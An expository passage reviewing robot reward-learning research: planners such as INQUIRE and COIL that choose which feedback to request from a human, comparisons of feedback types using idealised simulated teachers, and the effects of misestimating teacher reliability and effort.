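INQUIRE, a planner that Fitzgerald and colleagues published in 2022, chooses between demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and good-or-bad judgements. It picks the request that should teach it the most, and can take the cost of each form into account.

Vats, Zhao and colleagues, in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025), object that such methods consider one task at a time. A lesson that takes more effort than it saves on today's task may save effort overall over the next month. Suppose the owner needs one minute to carry a mug herself and eight minutes to teach the arm to do it. If she expects only five more mugs, the robot should leave them to her, but if she expects 100, it should ask for the lesson at the first one and save her 92 minutes.

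The planner COIL can ask the person to teach a skill, do the task, or state a preference, such as which shelf a plate belongs on. Each request has a fixed cost. Choosing among requests is like deciding where to build warehouses, because a warehouse costs money to open but can then serve all the customers nearby, just as a skill takes effort to teach but then serves all similar tasks. Good approximate methods for the warehouse problem already exist, so COIL can plan quickly even for a long list of tasks. It asks about a preference when the expected saving from the answer is at least the cost of asking.

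COIL also allows for lessons that fail. If it starts with the equivalent of one success and one failure, it estimates a 50 per cent chance that a lesson will work. After three failed lessons the estimate falls to 20 per cent, and the planner may leave that kind of task to the person. Planners that didn't adapt like this kept requesting lessons that failed.

COIL reduced the total cost, compared with the best alternative, by 12 to 20 per cent in simulated manipulation tasks and by 23 per cent on a real conveyor, where a person and a robot packed objects into bins. The total is calculated from the costs assigned in the planner, so the reduction would mean less work for a person only if those costs matched her actual effort.

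### What simulated teachers leave out

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six forms of teaching in ten simulated environments: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. A description scored a group of similar states and actions, for example "positions like these are worth 3". The two forms that used descriptions generally led to the best policies, although demonstrations did best in a swimming task.

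All the teachers were programs with access to the hidden reward. For descriptions, the program sorted the states and actions into 10,000 groups and reported the average reward of each. A person could hardly assign accurate scores to 10,000 groups of joint angles and speeds. The other forms also had 10,000 items each, which is a fair way to test how much a learner can extract from each item but ignores the teacher's time. At four seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take a person about 11 hours, and 10,000 corrections would presumably take much longer.

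*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also used an ideal teacher, who knows the true reward and never makes a mistake. In a small grid world, demonstrations left the fewest reward functions still possible at every budget from one to 20 requests, though comparisons nearly caught up at 15 to 20. A single demonstration is so informative because it shows that one trip is at least as good as every other trip from the same starting point. With unlimited requests, comparisons left fewer reward functions than demonstrations did, because a comparison can show which of two bad trips is worse and no number of perfect demonstrations can.

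Larian and colleagues also prove that teaching in a single environment can leave doubts that more teaching there cannot remove, as in the example of the moved chair. Their algorithm therefore picks a few environments that together expose as many differences as possible, then chooses requests within them. They tested it on two sets of 50 layouts, ten of which they kept for testing. In the simpler set, every form of teaching produced a reward that led to optimal behaviour in all the unseen layouts, while the same number of randomly chosen requests did worse.

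How much a form of teaching helps can also depend on the hazards present. In the other set, which contained lava, random emergency stops taught the learner more than random comparisons. The simulated teacher tended to stop the agent just before it entered the lava, while two random trips rarely differed in how much lava they touched. The algorithm counts environments and requests but not the teacher's time, so an emergency stop counts the same as a full demonstration.

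### When the robot misjudges its teacher

A robot that chooses requests by how much information it expects from them has to assume how reliable each answer will be. Suppose the owner cares about the laptop but loses control of the arm and guides it across the keyboard. As in the first example of noisy choice, the better trip has a reward of 2 and the other 1. If the robot assumes β = 1 for demonstrations, its belief that she cares about the laptop falls from 50 to 27 per cent, and one correct comparison at β = 1 restores it. If the robot assumes β = 3 for demonstrations, its belief falls to 5 per cent, and she has to answer three such comparisons correctly to restore it. The robot would also overestimate how much it could learn from another demonstration, and so ask for too many.

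Designers usually have to guess these numbers. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* used a β of 0.02 for demonstrations in most of its experiments, and 0.2 where a computer had produced a perfect demonstration. Metz and colleagues added errors to all six forms on a common scale, and called for studies of people to find suitable values for each.

Similar trouble arises when the teacher can choose the form of teaching herself. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the robot can also learn from her choice. If she pressed the emergency stop when she could have pushed the arm aside, perhaps no push would have made the trip acceptable. In their simulations, a robot that reasoned this way learned more as long as the simulated person chose the form on its merits, but its beliefs went badly wrong when the person chose at random. A real owner may choose for convenience, for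 example by pressing the stop because the button is closer than the arm.

Estimates of the teacher's time and effort are just as uncertain. Vats and colleagues cite other researchers' argument that learners which pick the most informative questions can tire their teachers, because the questions are difficult and often switch topics. A planner that moves between demonstrations, comparisons and requests for help may add to that effort, and a fixed estimate for each form of teaching leaves out the addition. The time and effort also differ between people. The owner who guides the arm in 60 seconds should start with a demonstration, while someone with a strong tremor who needs 300 seconds should only answer comparisons. A robot could time its teacher's first few responses and adjust its estimates, but it would still have to ask her how tiring they were.
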